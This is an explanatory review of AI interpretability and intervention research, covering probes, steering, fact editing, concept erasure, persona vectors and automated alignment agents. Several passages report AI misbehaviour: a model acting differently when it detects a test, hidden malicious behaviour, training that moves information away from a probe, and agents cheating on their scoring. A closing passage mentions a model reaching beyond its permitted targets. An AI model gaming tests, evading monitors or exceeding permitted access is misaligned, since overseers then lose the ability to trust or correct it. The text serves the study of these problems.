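In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared these methods on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Simple linear probes on the raw activations did better than probes built on SAE features, and the team cut back its research on SAEs. Other comparisons have had mixed results. Lamsiyah and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the baselines, since an apparent advantage for SAE features shrank once researchers gave the ordinary probes an equally good way to combine information across tokens.

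The result makes sense because the DeepMind probes learned from labelled examples of exactly what the team wanted to find, while an SAE learns without labels and may have split or absorbed the concept. The comparison can shift towards SAEs when labelled data are scarce. Templeton and colleagues made directions from the few examples they had used to find features, and could not interpret any of them. SAEs are also more useful when researchers don't know what to look for. For example, the Anthropic team found the inner-conflict feature in a test of deceptive behaviour without having predicted it.

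Neel Nanda and others at Google DeepMind have since argued for pragmatic interpretability. They would judge methods by results on measurable tasks that resemble future safety problems, and use whatever works, including methods that don't look inside the model. Barez and colleagues give the example of a study in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and separate teams tried to discover it. A task like this has a known answer, so researchers can compare techniques fairly.

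Some researchers still pursue full understanding, and Leo Gao set out their case in 2025. They reply that success on such tasks cannot guarantee that a more capable model is safe. In their view, a hidden goal that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by itself, and only a full account of the model could rule out faults that nobody thought to test for. Gao accepts that current tools fall far short of such an account. He proposes measuring progress by whether a mechanism is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it is meant to explain, starting with loose standards and tightening them as the methods improve.

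The two programmes disagree mainly about whether incomplete understanding becomes more useful as it grows. If a method that explains a quarter of a model catches roughly a quarter of its faults, the pragmatic approach is useful from the start. But if the dangerous faults tend to be in the part that no method explains, progress on ordinary tasks makes the model seem safer than it is. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth in a frontier model.

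Developers could also train models that are easier to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 need not worsen the loss if the feed-forward steps are made about 2.3 times as wide. Their evidence comes from five-layer models trained on stories, but the added width is modest enough that larger trials seem worthwhile. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether such models can ever be completely understood.

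### What developers report about their own models

Developers have mostly used interpretability for practical purposes. A system card, published with a new model, reports its abilities and safety test results. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, Anthropic reported that the model behaved differently when it saw signs of a test, which made its good results harder to interpret. The researchers found a direction in the activations associated with this awareness and suppressed it to observe how the model behaved without it. Barez and colleagues note that this did not explain how the model recognises a test.

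In Anthropic's 2026 work with the Jacobian lens, the readings from some safety tests included words such as "leverage" and "panic" when the model's answers contained nothing like them. In other tests, the readings included "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that had been hidden. The lens also worked on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. For one that had learned to write malicious code, the readings included "secretly" and "trick".

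All of this evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. In the deliberately trained models, the researchers also knew there was something to find. If a word like "secretly" appears in the readings, a developer has good reason to investigate further. Its absence is weak reassurance, because a fault may have no single word for it or may lie in the 90 per cent or more of the activity that the lens leaves out.

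## Changing a model through its internals

Anthropic's researchers used a reading of a model's internals to change the model when they removed representations of words such as "fake" from its activity. The argument's fourth premise is that people cannot reliably change what they cannot read. Researchers can test this by checking whether changes guided by a reading work better than changes made without one, and whether an accurate reading is enough to make a change succeed.

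### Steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs by adding a direction to its activations. To find a direction for frankness, researchers collect text that shows it and text that shows the opposite, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the second average from the first:

$$v = \frac{\bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}}{\lVert \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}\rVert}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\bar n\,v$$

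The program then applies the second formula at every token. The developer chooses the strength $\alpha$, and $\bar n$ makes strengths comparable between layers. If activations average (1.0, 2.0) for frank replies and (0.4, 1.2) for flattering ones, the direction is the difference, (0.6, 0.8). Adding twice that direction to an activation of (0.5, 0.5) gives (1.7, 2.1). The weights don't change, so the developer can turn the adjustment up, down or off.

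*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and refusal, in three open models with 4 to 12 billion weights. Another model scored the answers on a four-point scale. Steering reliably shifted the intended behaviour for 52 of the 67 in two of the models and for 47 in the third, so between a fifth and a third of the directions did not work reliably.

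Steering one behaviour with a direction that worked also significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for a random direction. Much of this came from a single pattern, in which the model became more elaborate or more terse.

The overlap between steering directions explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects. Superposition could explain side effects through this overlap, since if two feature directions overlap by 0.3, adding two units of one raises the reading of the other by 0.6. But that effect would be the same in both directions, and the measured side effects were not. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other significantly,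 18 to 26 per cent had opposite signs like this. A low overlap with the direction for refusal was also no evidence that steering would leave refusals unchanged.

Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how an added direction changes as it passes through later layers. They fitted this estimate to ordinary, unsteered text and used probes to read the result. For the side effects that their method flagged, it correctly predicted whether steering would strengthen or weaken the other behaviour 68 to 78 per cent of the time. Reading a model can therefore help a developer foresee what a change will do, but the predictions are wrong too often to guarantee the result.

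### Steering against a written prompt

A developer can also make an assistant frank by prompting it to be frank, which requires no knowledge of the activations. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompts and ordinary fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. The aim was to make each answer express one of 500 concepts, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 2. The researchers also measured harm to fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other properties.

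Every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt also did more damage overall. The strongest method, A-PSR, learns a direction and adjusts its strength token by token. On the larger model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points and worsened the average of eleven side-effect measures, each scaled to its own range, by 0.12. Steering did let developers push the effect further than a prompt could.

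To test the methods on unfamiliar inputs, the team gave the smaller model instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as well as English. The table shows the gain in the target concept and the loss of relevance to the user's instruction, both on the two-point scale.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
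|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| FLAS (a second network generates the change) | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

For most methods, the intended effect carried over when the language changed, but the damage grew. The simple difference of averages had a small effect that carried over fully, but its loss of relevance more than doubled. A developer who checked only for the target concept would have concluded that the method transferred perfectly.

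Sparse autoencoders haven't clearly solved the problem. They steered models poorly on an earlier benchmark, although Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got steering results close to those of light fine-tuning by using supervision to choose and label features.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work by Tan and colleagues in which many behaviours did not respond to steering at any layer or strength, and some moved the opposite way. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), investigated why, using 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering worked more reliably when individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of example separated cleanly along the resulting direction. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single straight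 direction poorly approximates how the model encodes the behaviour.

When a single direction approximates a property well, steering along it can transfer well to other tasks and models. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for stated confidence from mathematics problems alone, and steering along it also changed the models' stated confidence on general knowledge questions. Directions computed from base models also worked on the assistants built from them, which suggests that post-training leaves the direction for stated confidence largely unchanged.

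### Editing a single fact

Knowledge editing changes the weights so that a model gives a new answer to one question. Many methods treat a grid of weights $W$ in a feed-forward step as a memory. When the model reads "Paris", the step receives a vector $k$, the key, and outputs $Wk$, which helps later layers produce "France". To make the output some other vector $u$, an editor can add a correction. In its simplest form this is:

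$$W' = W + \frac{(u - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k \cdot k}$$

Multiplying the new grid by $k$ gives exactly $u$. For any other key $q$, the output shifts by $(u - Wk)$ times $(k \cdot q)/(k \cdot k)$. If a key is at right angles to $k$, its output doesn't change, but if "Marseille" has an overlap of 0.3 with "Paris", its output shifts by 30 per cent as much as the output for "Paris". The best-known method, ROME, uses statistics about typical keys to make a more careful correction of this kind.

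Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, scored ROME by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. A rise from 0.02 to 0.99, for example, scores 0.97/0.98, or 99 per cent. ROME averaged 99 per cent when it edited layer 6 of GPT-J, the 6-billion-weight model that Merullo and colleagues also studied. Researchers check for side effects by asking about similar subjects, and check whether the model has learned the new answer for only one wording by rewording the question.

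*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives a fuller set of scores for a version of Google's Gemma 3, which handles images as well as text. The paper's editing method scored 96 out of 100 for making the change, 91 for carrying it over to other forms of the question and 96 for leaving unrelated answers alone. On finer-grained versions of the last two tests, it scored 76 and 20. A method can therefore score well on the usual check for side effects and poorly on a more demanding one.

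### Where a fact is and where to change it

If reading a model tells developers where it stores a fact, one would expect that to be the best place for an edit. The makers of ROME chose its layers partly on this reasoning, using a method called causal tracing:

1. Give the model "The Space Needle is in the city of". It predicts "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle". The probability drops to 0.001.
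3. Run the noisy version again, but copy in the original activations from a few layers at one token. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the answer those activations carried.

If copying in some layers brings the probability back to 0.5, those layers restore about 54 per cent of what the noise destroyed.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and tried to edit each one at several layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, the facts with the strongest traces were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. Many facts seemed to be outside the layers that ROME normally edits, yet ROME still changed them, and it scored above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last.

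They suggest that an edit can override information that other layers add. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so if layer 18 adds three units towards "Seattle", an edit at layer 6 that adds five units towards "Rome" can outweigh them without changing layer 18. They are unsure about this account, since later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones and rearranging layers does great damage. They also tested erasing and reinforcing facts, for which location might have mattered more. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained in any test.

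The result covers only the choice of layer, for short English statements in models of up to 6 billion weights. Tracing had already helped show that feed-forward steps at the subject's last token are important for recalling facts, and ROME works best there. So some understanding helped the method's designers, but tracing each fact more precisely did not help them further.

Later studies disagree about how general this is. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) searched for the best possible change at a given location. In one case, changes at random locations worked as well as retraining the whole model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that the location itself can change with the wording of the prompt. For example, tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20.

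In other kinds of model, tracing can be a useful guide to where to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. The layers that tracing picked out matched the best ones to edit almost perfectly in one model (a correlation of 0.98) but only loosely in another (0.33). *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that process speech, edits worked better in places with a stronger trace. A developer can't know in advance how well tracing will predict the best place to edit, and trying the edit at several layers is a more direct test.

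### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure tries to remove something from a model instead of replacing it. The simplest kind subtracts whatever an activation contains along the concept's direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

In the earlier example, the vector at "kettle" was (0.4, 2.2) and heat was (0.6, 0.8). Erasing heat leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which is one unit of metal. Metal is unaffected only because the two directions are at right angles. A feature that overlaps the erased direction by 0.5 loses a quarter of its own reading, and anything the model encodes about heat in another form remains.

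Erasing a fact is harder to verify than editing one, because a model that no longer gives the fact as an answer may still contain it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) tried to remove facts such as which athletes play basketball. It distinguishes the parts of a model that look up a fact from the later parts that turn it into an answer. Methods that chose locations by their effect on the output, including causal tracing, mostly altered the later parts. The paper argues that this makes erasure less robust, since the lookup still works and the model could reach the fact by another route. A developer can check for this with the relearning test, which measures how quickly the facts come back. Unlike in the work on changing single facts, a better understanding of the mechanism did help identify a better place to intervene.

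### Reading the model while training it

Developers can also use internal readings to decide how to train. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy, computed in much the same way as steering directions. To judge a dataset before fine-tuning, they compare its answers with the answers the model would have given to the same prompts, and measure how far the two differ along the trait's direction:

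$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(h_i^{\text{data}} - h_i^{\text{own}}\big)\cdot v$$

If the dataset's answers average 1.4 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own answers average 0.5, the difference of 0.9 is a sign that training on this data will make the model more sycophantic. The researchers reported that the measure could flag both whole datasets and individual examples that would shift a model's character. This helps because a dataset's effect may not be obvious from reading it, as the insecure code in the emergent misalignment experiments showed. But a developer has to name a trait before computing its direction, so the method cannot detect a shift in a trait that nobody thought to measure.

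*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from Goodfire, a company founded to develop interpretability, goes further and proposes choosing what a model learns from each example. If a training example solves a maths problem in pirate speech, ordinary training would teach the model both the maths and the pirate speech. Goodfire applies the attribution formula used to explain answers, $f_i\,(g \cdot d_i)$, with $g$ as the gradient of the training loss. This produces a list of the features the example would affect, including mathematics, pirate speech and a habit of starting sentences with "So". A developer could then let the model learn the mathematics but not the pirate speech.

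Goodfire says that deleting the pirate direction from each update does not stop the model from learning the pirate behaviour, because the model learns it another way. The company reports that other algorithms work, though so far mostly on fairly simple behaviours. The essay does not describe these algorithms.

Researchers worry about a similar problem with any training that uses an internal signal. Suppose a probe reads the direction (0.6, 0.8) to detect when a model is inventing a fact, and training penalises high readings. Training can lower the penalty by making the model invent fewer facts, or by moving the same information to the direction (−0.8, 0.6), where the probe reads zero, while later layers adapt to the change. Training favours whichever change reduces the penalty more easily. In the second case, the model is no more honest, and developers can no longer use the probe to detect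 invented facts.

Goodfire agrees that simple versions of this training go wrong in this way, so it attaches the probe to a frozen copy of the model. The copy processes each answer that the model in training writes, and the probe's reading of the copy's activations determines the reward. The model in training can't raise its reward by moving information around internally, because the probe doesn't read its activations. The remaining way to cheat is to write made-up claims that the copy's activations don't reveal as made up.

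According to the company, this reduced hallucinations and held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and the probe still worked on the trained model's own activations. The company has an interest in the result, and the essay gives no figures, referring readers instead to a forthcoming paper, so the claim is promising but not yet established.

Goodfire also suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and a different set for the final check. Training tools have to be fast and use little compute, while a check before release can take longer and use more. This only works if the two sets of tools fail in different ways. Goodfire concedes that the most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent things, and that all such solutions are hypothetical until someone tests them thoroughly.

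### Repairing a model without explaining it

The strongest case that developers can control a model without understanding it comes from AI systems that do the research themselves. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) described an automated agent that reduced known faults in language models, such as sycophancy and political bias. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reported a larger trial, done as part of an Anthropic fellowship, on ten faults: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealed uncertainty.

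For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel on an open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the result, and the agent kept trying for up to 48 hours. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions, and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

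The score on each benchmark is the share of the gap to perfection that the training closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

One hallucination benchmark had a baseline of 0.577, so a score of about 0.79 would close half the gap. The team used three to five benchmarks for each fault and combined the results with a geometric mean. If a method closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third, its score would be 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for an ordinary average. A method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero.

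Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, they also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. They reduced most of the faults in open-ended conversations run by Petri, an automated testing tool, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, they did not fully close the gap for any fault, and about three quarters of it remained for the fault that improved least.

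The methods were mostly familiar. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 per cent used preference training. Across all the methods, 74 per cent used training data that included text the model had written, so the agents were often strengthening behaviour the model was already capable of. The agents used their understanding of internals in a supporting role. Methods against jailbreaks combined fine-tuning with edits to a known refusal direction, and some of the work on sycophancy used steering to produce cleaner training examples. The agents did not need to know why the model had the fault in either case.

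The repairs seem to have made the models worse at following instructions, which the headline result does not show. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general abilities, but their test could detect only losses of about 11 to 13 percentage points or more. Scores for following checkable instructions fell in all ten of the winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but all ten scores are unlikely to have fallen by chance.

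The team also compared the agents with 28 human safety researchers, whose ideas scored lower on all seven faults the humans worked on. The comparison is weak evidence about who is better at research, because the humans had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts. It does show that trying many repairs and measuring each one can substitute for insight.

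A further trial used a model much nearer the frontier, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on about 2,400 examples, scored 65 per cent on the Petri tests, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Claude Sonnet 5 had optimised for these same tests, so the score probably overstates how well the model would behave elsewhere.

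These repairs depend on a test that detects the fault. When the researchers let agents optimise for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others, so even a known fault needs several independent tests. The agents would have no score to improve if a fault were unknown, too rare to appear in a few hundred questions, or visible only in tasks lasting days. The researchers did not check whether the repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. They caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, and warn that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

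In its later assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can solve only by going beyond its permitted targets.
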